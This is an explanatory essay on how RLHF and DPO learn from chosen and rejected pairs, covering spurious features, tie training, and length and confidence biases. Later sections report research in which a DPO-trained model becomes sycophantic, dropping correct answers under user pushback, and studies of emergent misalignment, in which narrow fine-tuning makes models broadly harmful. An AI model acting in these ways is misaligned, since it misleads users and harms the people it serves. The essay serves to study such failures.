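# Does binary preference training teach models why a response was rejected?

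## How models are trained on chosen and rejected responses

Preference training adjusts a language model's behaviour using comparisons between responses. Developers take a prompt and two responses, mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, and repeat this for many thousands of prompts. They then train the model to favour the chosen responses over the rejected ones. Lambert's online textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with a version of this process.

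The label shows which response was rejected, but not why. People reject responses because they are false, rude, or ignore what the user asked for, and the label is the same in each case. It is therefore unclear whether a model learns these separate reasons or only the surface differences that happen to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

Take four pairs:

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
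|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A student asks for evidence that sleep helps memory | A summary of the evidence, with no paper named | The same summary, plus a reference to a journal article that does not exist |
| Rudeness | A customer asks for the third time how to reset a router | The steps | The same steps, after a sneer about people who do not read |
| Length | An editor asks for a summary in under 50 words | An accurate summary of 45 words | An accurate summary of 140 words |
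| Safety | A tenant asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles | Advice to use bleach alone, with a window open | Advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas |

A reader can tell from each row why the response was rejected, and the failure type (the kind of fault that made it lose) differs from row to row. But a preference pair consists only of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The training algorithm never receives the failure types named in the left-hand column.

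### Imitation, rankings and rewards

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT on the citation pair would use only the chosen response, making its words more probable. It would not use the invented article, because SFT has no way to present a response as bad.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, describes the best-known early recipe. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for SFT. They then ranked four to nine model responses to each of a larger set of prompts, with a ranking of nine responses yielding 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs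 a single number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

Getting from pairs to numbers requires an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

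P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.

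The reward is one number, so a response with an invented citation and a response with a sneer can receive the same reward. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a 2026 article from a company that studies the internals of models, makes the related criticism that training reduces a messy set of goals to a single number, which also reflects whatever correlates with those goals.

OpenAI collected something close to reasons. Besides giving an overall quality score, its labelers ticked boxes for hallucination, failure to follow the instruction, harmful advice and several other faults. But Ouyang and colleagues used the ticks to evaluate models, and the only label in their reward model's loss function is which response won. Even so, on tasks where the answer should come from the supplied text, the finished models made things up about half as often as GPT-3, the model they started from (21% of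 the time against 41%). So a fault can become rarer without a training label for it. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the rankings from that of the demonstrations, or show whether the models learned anything about fabrication itself.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

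The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is to earn a high reward minus β times the drift from a frozen starting model, the reference model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. For any reward function r, the policy that does best on this objective is

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

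In words: start from the reference model's probabilities and multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[πᵣ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that mentions only the language model and its reference:

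L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Each logarithm here is a log-ratio: it measures how much likelier or less likely a response has become since training began. Call β times the log-ratio r̂(y). The gradient, which fixes the direction of each training step, is then

∇L = −β · w · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ), with w = σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) )

The developer picks the constant β once and uses the same value for the citation pair and the safety pair. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one and shrinks as the model gets the order right, so it reflects how badly the model misjudges a pair but not what is wrong with the rejected response. The bracket contains two directions of change, one that makes the chosen text more probable and one that makes the rejected text less probable.

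Lambert writes the whole DPO loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF. Apart from β, the inputs for each pair are four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each under the model being trained and under the reference model. The loss has no term for invention or rudeness, or for whether two pairs share a fault. Li, Wang and Zhao (2026) describe DPO as a standard approach and observe that existing methods treat all preference pairs uniformly. Developers can add a written reason or a fault label to the data, but doing so changes the method.

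Some numbers make the point concrete. Suppose that training with β = 0.1 reaches the citation pair. The chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. Then:

- the two scores are r̂(y⁺) = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and r̂(y⁻) = 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3
- the margin between them is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5
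- the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474
- the weight is w = σ(−0.5), or about 0.378

At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, the loss was 0.693 and the weight was 0.5. The model has since improved on this pair, so its next update from the pair is weaker.

Replacing the citation pair with the rudeness pair, with the same log-ratios, changes none of the figures. The figures also stay the same if the log-ratios are −1 and −6, although the chosen response is then only about 37% as likely as it was before training. As Lambert notes, the loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the model becomes less likely to give the good answer. DPO therefore doesn't strictly require the model even to imitate the chosen response.

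### Where a reason could come from

If the equations contain no reason, any reason must come from the texts. The citation pair and the rudeness pair produce different updates because the words in the bracket differ, and rejected responses across a dataset may share faults. The model also processes these texts using whatever concepts it acquired in pretraining. But the texts differ in many ways, and the label does not indicate which difference mattered.

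*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified case in which a model's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. In this case, DPO reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, and the gradient for one pair is −β · w · Δφ, where Δφ is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses on each feature.

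The citation pair illustrates this with three features: whether the response cites a non-existent article, whether it cites anything at all, and its length in tens of words. The rejected response cites a non-existent article and the chosen response cites nothing, so the difference is −1 on each of the first two features. If the reference adds 20 words, the difference on length is −2. With the weight from the worked example, one step lowers the model's weights on false citations and on citations of any kind by 0.038 times the learning rate each, and its weight on length by twice as much. This pair alone therefore supports "do not invent sources", "do not cite sources" and "be brief" equally well.

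Other pairs could help separate citing a fake article from citing anything at all. If both responses cite an article but only one of the articles is real, the responses don't differ on "cites anything", so the pair doesn't change that feature's weight. Real datasets may not contain enough such pairs. Unlike a weighted sum of fixed features, a large network can also change its features during training, and they may already be organised around concepts such as falsehood.

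Still, Goodfire found evidence for the worry about citations when it examined models after DPO on Dolci, an open dataset of roughly 260,000 preference pairs. On sensitive topics, the models gave many more links than before training, and manual inspection showed that the addresses were almost always made up. The models had evidently learned to favor authoritative-looking links, whether or not the links worked.

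In some recent datasets, the label depends on which model wrote the response, so there may be no specific reason why a response was rejected. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models, took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected responses from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Small models invent things and miss instructions more often, so the rejected responses will contain many real faults, but they will also contain the small model's habits of style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs from a single pair of models with pairs from a wider mix, and finds that reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, differs by about 27% between the two. The paper attributes the gap to signals, beyond the intended preference, that reveal which model wrote a response.

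### Explicit and implicit reward models

RLHF and DPO both produce a way to score responses, but they compute the score differently. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. An explicit reward model, such as OpenAI's, computes the score by applying an added output layer to the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. An implicit reward model is the score r̂ from the DPO equations, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Every DPO-trained model defines an implicit reward model without any added parts.

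Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. However, implicit reward models generalise less well to new wording, so evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Four meanings of "learning why"

The question whether a model learns why a response lost is ambiguous. It could mean any of the following.

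1. Transfer: the model avoids the same fault in new wording and new domains. After training on the citation pair, it also stops inventing court cases.
2. Isolation: the model penalises each fault when that fault occurs alone. Given two polite, brief and safe answers that differ only in whether the cited article exists, it scores the false one lower.
3. Separation: the model has separate internal features for each fault, and these features drive its behaviour. A feature that responds to rudeness but has no effect on what the model writes does not count.
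4. Naming: when someone asks why a response lost, the model gives the right reason.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a model reacts to the citation pair by never citing anything again, it will not invent court cases, so it does well on transfer, but it fails isolation because it does not prefer a real article to a false one. Another model may be able to explain what is wrong with a sneer and still sneer. It may have learned to do so in pretraining, before it saw any preference pairs, which is why a test of separation or naming needs a comparison with the model before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues rely on much the same distinction between knowledge and behavior when they remark that a model should be aware of a common misconception without asserting it.

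Razin and colleagues found a similar split when they trained implicit reward models on a puzzle. The chosen response was a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, and the rejected response was a route that fails to do so. On new puzzles, the models scored the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, but they produced no correct routes when prompted to generate one.

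There are three competing views of what preference pairs can teach. The first is that the model learns only surface differences, because each update reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. This includes spurious features, which are properties such as length that go with being chosen but are not why a response is better. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) stress in *Selective Tie Learning* that adding more pairs of the same kind does not remove this error. The second view is that the model works out the reasons itself from concepts it already has. Ouyang and colleagues raised this possibility early on when they suggested that their models had generalised the notion of "following instructions" to languages and tasks that were rare in training. The third view is that a model learns a reason only when the pairs single it out, which requires chosen and rejected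 responses that differ in the fault and in little else.

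## The case that only surface differences are learned

Moya and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the first view. They simplify the model to a weighted sum of fixed features, which lets them calculate which features it will end up rewarding. They separate spurious features, such as length, from causal features, which determine how good the response is. Causal features include whether the response's claims are true and whether it follows the instruction. A feature can be as small as a single token or as broad as the tone of a whole answer.

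Moya and colleagues argue that preference training almost always leads a model to put some weight on spurious features, however much data developers collect. A model that had learned only the right reasons would put no weight on them.

### The first updates

At the start of training, the weight w in the gradient −β · w · Δφ is ½ for every pair, so averaging over the whole dataset gives

∇L ≈ −(β/2) μ, where μ = E[Δφ]

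The vector μ holds the average difference between chosen and rejected responses on each feature, and the first training step moves the weights in its direction. If chosen responses are longer on average, the model starts to reward length at this step, regardless of why they are longer.

### Where the weights settle

Later steps might undo this early drift, so the argument also needs the point at which training stops. Write θ for the change in the weights since the reference model. While the margins βθ·Δφ stay well below 1, the logistic function is close to a straight line and w ≈ ½ − (β/4) θ·Δφ. Substituting this into the average gradient gives

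∇L ≈ −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ, where Σ = E[Δφ Δφᵀ]

Σ is a matrix of average products. Its diagonal holds the average squared difference on each feature, and its other entries record how far two features rise and fall together. The weights stop changing when the gradient is zero:

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Under this equation, spurious features can gain weight in two ways, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias and correlation leakage. Suppose β = 1 and there is one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1.

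Mean bias occurs when chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average than rejected ones. Suppose the mean differences are 0.04 on accuracy and 0.04 on length, and the two features are uncorrelated. The equation then reduces to θ = 2μ. Both weights are 0.08, so the model rewards a unit of length as much as a unit of accuracy.

Correlation leakage can occur even when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Suppose the mean differences are (0.04, 0), but the correlation between accuracy and length is 0.5. There are now two equations to solve:

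θ_accuracy + 0.5 θ_length = 0.08

0.5 θ_accuracy + θ_length = 0

The solution is about (0.107, −0.053), so the model penalises length although chosen responses are no shorter than rejected ones. This happens because, for small margins, minimising the DPO loss amounts to bringing every pair's margin as close as possible to the same value. Accuracy varies from pair to pair, and length varies with it, so subtracting some length cancels part of that variation without lowering the average margin.

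The theorem states that the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero if either the mean difference on spurious features or their correlation with causal features is nonzero. A footnote defines "generically" as outside a set of cases of measure zero, in which the effects of the mean difference and the correlation cancel exactly.

### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

The solution for θ depends only on μ and Σ, which are properties of the data source. Training on more pairs brings a model closer to that solution but does not change it.

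Moya and colleagues therefore split the shortfall in deployment into estimation error and shift error. Estimation error comes from having finitely many pairs and shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. Shift error comes from the spurious weights and stays the same size even with unlimited data.

The spurious weights do harm only under distribution shift. With the weights (0.08, 0.08), the average margin on the training data is 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0064, and half of it comes from length. If the better responses in new data are shorter by the same amount, the average margin becomes 0.0032 − 0.0032 = 0, so the model no longer scores the better response higher on average. If better responses stay longer, the weight on length does no harm, and tests on held-out data from the same source won't detect it.

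Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks, which received causal and spurious features scrambled together. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation in the test data, accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### An exception to the theorem

The theorem treats μ and Σ as free to vary independently, but the way in which people label pairs can tie them together. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and respond to causal features alone. Call their true weights θ†, with a zero for every spurious feature. If two responses differ by d, the first wins with probability σ(θ†·d). It contributes d to the mean difference when it wins and −d when it loses, so the expected contribution is (2σ(θ†·d) − 1)d. For small differences this is about ½(θ†·d)d, and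 averaging over pairs gives

μ ≈ ½ Σθ†

With β = 1, the equilibrium is θ = 2Σ⁻¹μ = θ†. The model recovers the annotators' true weights, and the spurious weight vanishes.

For example, let the true weights be (0.08, 0) and the correlation 0.5. The mean differences are then (0.04, 0.02). Chosen responses are longer on average, and length is correlated with accuracy, so both of the theorem's conditions hold. But the learned weights are still (0.08, 0), because the two routes cancel.

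| Mean difference in accuracy | Mean difference in length | Correlation | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.107 | −0.053 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

In the last three rows, only the mean difference in length changes. Because accurate answers tend to be longer, one would expect a difference of 0.02. The model rewards length when the difference is larger than accuracy explains and penalises it when the difference is smaller. So a correlation between length and being chosen does not by itself teach the model to value length.

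The exception also holds without the small-margin approximation. Given unlimited data from a logistic process, logistic regression on the same features recovers that process's weights, up to the scale set by β.

Technically, this case belongs to the measure-zero set that the theorem leaves out. But it is hardly a freak coincidence. Both RLHF and DPO assume Bradley-Terry preferences, and Moya and colleagues themselves assume that changing only spurious features would leave people's preferences unchanged. Put these two assumptions together, give the model the right features, and the spurious weight is zero. To get a nonzero weight at the end of training, one of three further things has to be true:

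- The labels are biased, because annotators reward length for its own sake.
- Developers select the pairs in a way that breaks the link between μ and Σ, for instance by always taking the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another.
- The model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent or detect the features that led annotators to choose as they did.

Moya and colleagues never state this exception. They correctly note in their discussion that the theory does not require Bradley-Terry annotators, since it depends only on the statistics of feature differences. But if Bradley-Terry annotators responded only to causal features, those statistics would take exactly the values at which the effect disappears.

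One run in an appendix comes close to testing the point. The simulated annotators respond only to causal features, which are correlated with the spurious ones, and the model trains for 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs. The spurious weights overshoot the predicted value and then drift down, ending somewhat above it. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that had grown too large for the approximation to hold. The exception would also produce a rise and fall like this. In the third row of the table, the linearised updates raise the weight on length to about 0.015, when the weight on accuracy is about 0.049, and then bring it back to zero. A short training run could therefore leave a model with some weight on length even if the labels were perfectly fair.

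The paper's other simulations differ from the exception. In the main linear experiment, the labels depend on the full feature difference, including the spurious part. The experiment on deployment error uses labels based on causal features alone, but it caps the size of the weight vector, which may keep the model from reaching the true weights. In a toy example for RLHF, the spurious feature never appears without a particular causal feature, so a model could not distinguish the two from any number of pairs.

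In the neural-network experiment, which is the most instructive, the labels depend only on an underlying quality that the network cannot observe directly. The network receives causal features that measure quality with a noise level of 1.0, and a shortcut feature that responds six times as strongly to quality with a noise level of 0.15. A network that predicted the labels as well as possible would rely heavily on the shortcut, even though the labels are unbiased. Language models are plausibly in a similar position. For example, a model can tell whether an answer cites a journal article even if it cannot tell whether the article exists. This seems a better argument for the first view than the theorem, because it doesn't require biased labels. Its strength depends on how well the model can already detect the real fault.

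In a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) make the stronger claim that the result holds with unlimited data and error-free labels. Error-free labels are not Bradley-Terry labels, so the exception does not strictly cover them. But if the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, μ is again proportional to Σθ† and the linearised solution again puts no weight on spurious features, so the stronger claim also needs a further condition.

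### Tie training

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses to the dataset. The two responses in each pair should differ in spurious features. Developers either assign the "chosen" label at random or include each pair twice, once in each order. The DPO loss stays the same.

Random labels push the model towards indifference. Suppose the model scores the longer of two equally good answers higher by a margin of 1. If the random label agrees with the model, the update is scaled by σ(−1), or about 0.27. If the label disagrees, it is scaled by σ(1), or about 0.73. Both cases are equally common, so on average training reduces the weight on length until the model scores the two answers equally. The updates do not change the weight on accuracy, because the two answers are equally accurate.

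In the equilibrium equation, ties contribute nothing to μ and add only to the spurious part of Σ. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, λ₀ the average squared spurious difference in those pairs, and σ² the same quantity for ties. Under simplifying assumptions, the spurious weight shrinks at least to this fraction of its former size:

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

With 30% ties and σ² equal to five times λ₀, the fraction is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 0.32. In the mean-bias example, the weights on accuracy and length go from (0.08, 0.08) to (0.08, 0.025). In the leakage example, they go from (0.107, −0.053) to about (0.087, −0.014), which brings the accuracy weight closer to the 0.08 it would have if length were not a feature. With several spurious features, the proof needs an extra assumption to rule out badly designed ties.

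Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. Each prompt described a traveller's needs and two hotels, and the model had to pick the better one. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined a hotel's true value, and the labels depended only on that value. The descriptions also included spurious details, such as the street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, which had a correlation of 0.99 with true value in the training data.

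The researchers trained the model with DPO for one epoch on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the enlarged dataset. In "informative" ties, two hotels of nearly equal value had opposite extremes of the spurious details, assigned at random. In "non-informative" ties, the spurious details still followed the small difference in value. Each test set contained 2,000 pairs.

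| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, but both kinds of tie used the same amount, and informative ties helped more on the reversed test. In a separate sweep, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data. The first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 points of that gain.

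The drop from 92% to 64% shows that ordinary preference training left the model relying on irrelevant details. The labels were fair, so annotator bias can't explain this. More likely, using the lobby and the staff was easier for a small model to learn in a short training run than weighing price against distance.

However, the experiment counts against the claim that models learn *only* surface differences. A model that used only the spurious details would have got almost every reversed pair wrong. The actual model got 64% right, and 74% when the details carried no information, so it must also have relied on the features that mattered. The results include no score for Llama before preference training, so some of this reliance may have come from pretraining.

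This experiment mainly tests isolation, one of the four meanings of "learning why", because the reversed test separates quality from the details that used to accompany it. It provides little evidence about whether a model distinguishes one type of failure from another. The accuracy score records only whether the model avoided the worse hotel, regardless of whether that hotel was overpriced or remote.

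Tie training also depends on someone recognising a tie. When one commenter on their post objected that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset "seems somewhat like cheating", Thornley and colleagues replied that developers do not need to know which spurious features are present, as long as the tied responses happen to differ in them. Another commenter pointed out that judges cannot see real quality, only what looks good after careful inspection. Thornley and colleagues agreed that tie training cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available; it can only reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance.

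### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

Researchers have documented several spurious preferences in models trained on real data, the best known being a preference for longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects published evidence on the subject, reports that longer responses are systematically over-represented among chosen ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) aims to correct biases including length and formatting habits such as paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks.

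Not all current reward models favour length, though. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. On school maths questions, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer of about 171 words and a wordy correct one of about 477. An older model was no better than chance at picking the concise correct answer over the incorrect one, but often picked the wordy correct answer. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot.

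This resembles the second row of the table of weights, where chosen and rejected responses have equal average length and the model learns to penalise length. The resemblance does not prove that correlation leakage was the cause, but it shows why balancing average length is not a safe fix. If good answers tend to be longer, a balanced dataset contains chosen responses that are shorter than their quality would predict.

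Length can also be part of what people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Reward models also rely on several correlated spurious features, so correcting for length can shift the pressure of later training onto the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* names agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the most likely. Fein and colleagues found a strong preference for confidence in all five models. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

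Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, is the most puzzling of these cases. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "That's wrong!" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

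The chosen responses did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones, so mean bias, the obvious explanation, does not fit the data. A language model acting as judge labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one of two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

The choice of models that wrote the responses did predict sycophancy. About half of the pairs used Qwen 3 32B for the chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B for the rejected one, and the larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels produced a rate of 0.6%, far below the rate before training. Across 15 pairs of source models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's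 rate.

The effect also grew with the number of pairs, and Blank and colleagues could not trace it to a few bad examples. Removing up to 60,000 pairs, chosen by a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, did not reduce the effect. Training on pairs that a GPT model had judged, with responses from a larger pool of models, produced less than half the effect of training on the full dataset.

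These results fit the argument about selected pairs. The label in the Qwen data depended on who wrote the response, so the well-specified exception gives no protection, and more data of the same kind made the problem worse. The results fit the phrase "surface differences" less well, because the model learned a disposition of the larger Qwen model from responses that rarely showed it. Neither a human reader nor an automated judge would have found that disposition by comparing the two sets of responses.

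## The case that models work out the reasons themselves

Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs that rarely displayed sycophancy, so a model can take more from a set of pairs than a reader would find in it. On the second view, it can also take the annotators' reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. A pretrained model already represents properties such as falsehood, rudeness and irrelevance.
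2. In a varied set of pairs, those properties are the simplest account of which responses lost.
3. Training favours the simplest account of the labels, so it only has to attach a value to concepts that the model already has.

Variety matters because a single pair, such as the citation pair, has too many possible explanations. If the data also includes pairs in which the rejected response invents a court case or gets a date wrong, and pairs in which the chosen response cites a real article, an explanation based on surface features needs a new clause for each kind of error and exceptions for the real articles. The simpler explanation that the rejected responses contain false claims covers all of these pairs.

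Some developers describe preference training similarly. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese video company Bilibili trained a small chat model with SFT and then with DPO on over 100,000 pairs. They write that contrasting chosen and rejected responses teaches the model which kinds of request to refuse and the constraints in an instruction, and they cite length control as a success. Their measurements support this only weakly. DPO raised the instruction-following score from 2.143 to 2.178 on an in-house test scored out of 3, and they give no separate figures for length control or refusals. People also constructed the instruction-following pairs by hand, so those pairs may have singled out the constraint, as the third view requires.

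One of Bilibili's findings counts against the argument. The developers trained the model to refuse unsafe requests, using as the chosen response either a refusal written by a person or one the model had written when told to refuse. The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, which the developers attributed to wording the model was unlikely to produce. The model-written refusals had neither effect. The reason for refusing was the same in both cases, so a model that had extracted only the reason would have learned the same thing from either.

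### What the theory of DPO guarantees

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, prove a theorem that comes close to formalising the idea of attaching values to existing concepts. They consider K values, such as risk aversion and open-mindedness. In their main example, each prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement. The theorem covers single-token responses.

The model represents each prompt as a vector. Prompts that fit value i cluster around b + cᵢ, and prompts that oppose it cluster around b − cᵢ. The vector b is common to all prompts, and cᵢ is a vector of length 1 that stands for the concept behind value i. The concept vectors are at right angles to one another and to b. Training changes only the model's output layer, so the representations stay fixed.

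Let rⱼ be the DPO margin on pair j. Up to a constant that sets the speed of training, it grows at the rate

(1/N) Σᵢ β² σ(−rᵢ) · sᵢⱼ · (gᵢ·gⱼ)

Here N is the number of training pairs, gᵢ is the representation of prompt i, and sᵢⱼ measures how much the responses in pairs i and j overlap. It is 2 if the pairs have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, and 0 if they have no token in common. One pair therefore affects another only if their responses overlap and the model represents their prompts as similar. If b has length ¼, the product gᵢ·gⱼ is about 1.06 for two prompts in the same cluster and about 0.06 for prompts about different values, so training on risk aversion mostly changes the model's answers about risk. The model keeps the values separate because pretraining gave them different directions, and DPO only has to link each direction to an answer.

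The theorem bounds the share of new pairs on which training fails to move the model towards the chosen response. With Q examples in each cluster, after a limited amount of training, this share is at most

2KQ² e^(−Q/45)

The bound drops below 5% at about 880 examples per cluster for ten values and about 995 for a hundred. The required number of examples per value thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, which supports the idea that a model can learn many reasons at once.

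However, the bound itself holds only with some probability, which in the simplified theorem is at least

1 − 8KQ^(9/4) exp(−min(c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256))

for some constant c. With ten values and 880 examples, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing at that size. Whatever c is, the expression turns positive only above roughly 160,000 examples per cluster. The logarithmic trend is more informative than the specific numbers.

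The theorem's assumptions matter even more. It requires clusters so tight that a typical prompt lies within about 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the two centres for each value are 2 apart. This is a strong form of the assumption that the model already has the relevant concepts. The theorem also assumes that every cluster has one fixed chosen token and one fixed rejected token, that no spurious feature competes with the concept, and that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In the citation pair, the fault is somewhere inside a long response, and the two responses also differ in other ways. Im and Li derive an expression for longer responses but don't prove a guarantee for them.

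Their experiments give some support to the assumption about concepts. They extracted Llama-3.1-8B's representations of statements expressing ten attitudes, or "personas". After they subtracted the shared component, the representations of different personas were nearly at right angles. They also trained the whole model with DPO on 1 to 16 personas, and the margins grew more slowly when there were more personas. But the attitude in a statement such as "I prefer low-risk investments" is explicit. It is harder to tell that a journal article does not exist, and these results do not show that a model represents that fault as cleanly.

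### Concepts that already carry values

If training attached values to neutral concepts, two models trained on the same pairs should end up with much the same values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this by having reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Google's Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest and the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest.

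Christian and colleagues trained their own explicit reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same pairs and settings for each. In training on about 77,000 pairs, the gap in values narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs.

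These results support the claim that pretrained concepts shape what a model learns from preferences. They count somewhat against the conclusion that the model recovers the *annotators'* reasons. Models trained on the same pairs learned different values, so the labels must not have fully determined what the models learned, and each model's pretraining determined the rest. However, one-word answers to grand questions are very different from most preference data, and the labels may constrain models better when responses have ordinary faults.

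### When the simplest account is too simple

Another problem with the claim about simplicity is that the simplest explanation of the labels may not separate the reasons for rejection. Suppose every false, rude or unsafe response in a dataset is rejected. "Bad response" explains those labels more simply than three separate faults do. A model that learned only this might still avoid all three faults in new domains, and so do well on transfer.

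Work on emergent misalignment suggests that models may be able to work out the reasons themselves. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. The models were fine-tuned on harmful data rather than preference pairs, so the comparison is only an analogy. But if efficiency decides what a model learns, the model may favour a concept much broader than the reason for any particular rejection.

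The broad concept also does not apply equally everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied 12 combinations of models and harmful datasets. After training, responses tended to be more harmful when the new prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's representations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. When they changed the format of the training examples but kept the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If a model had simply attached a value to the concept of harm, its behavior would not depend so heavily on format.

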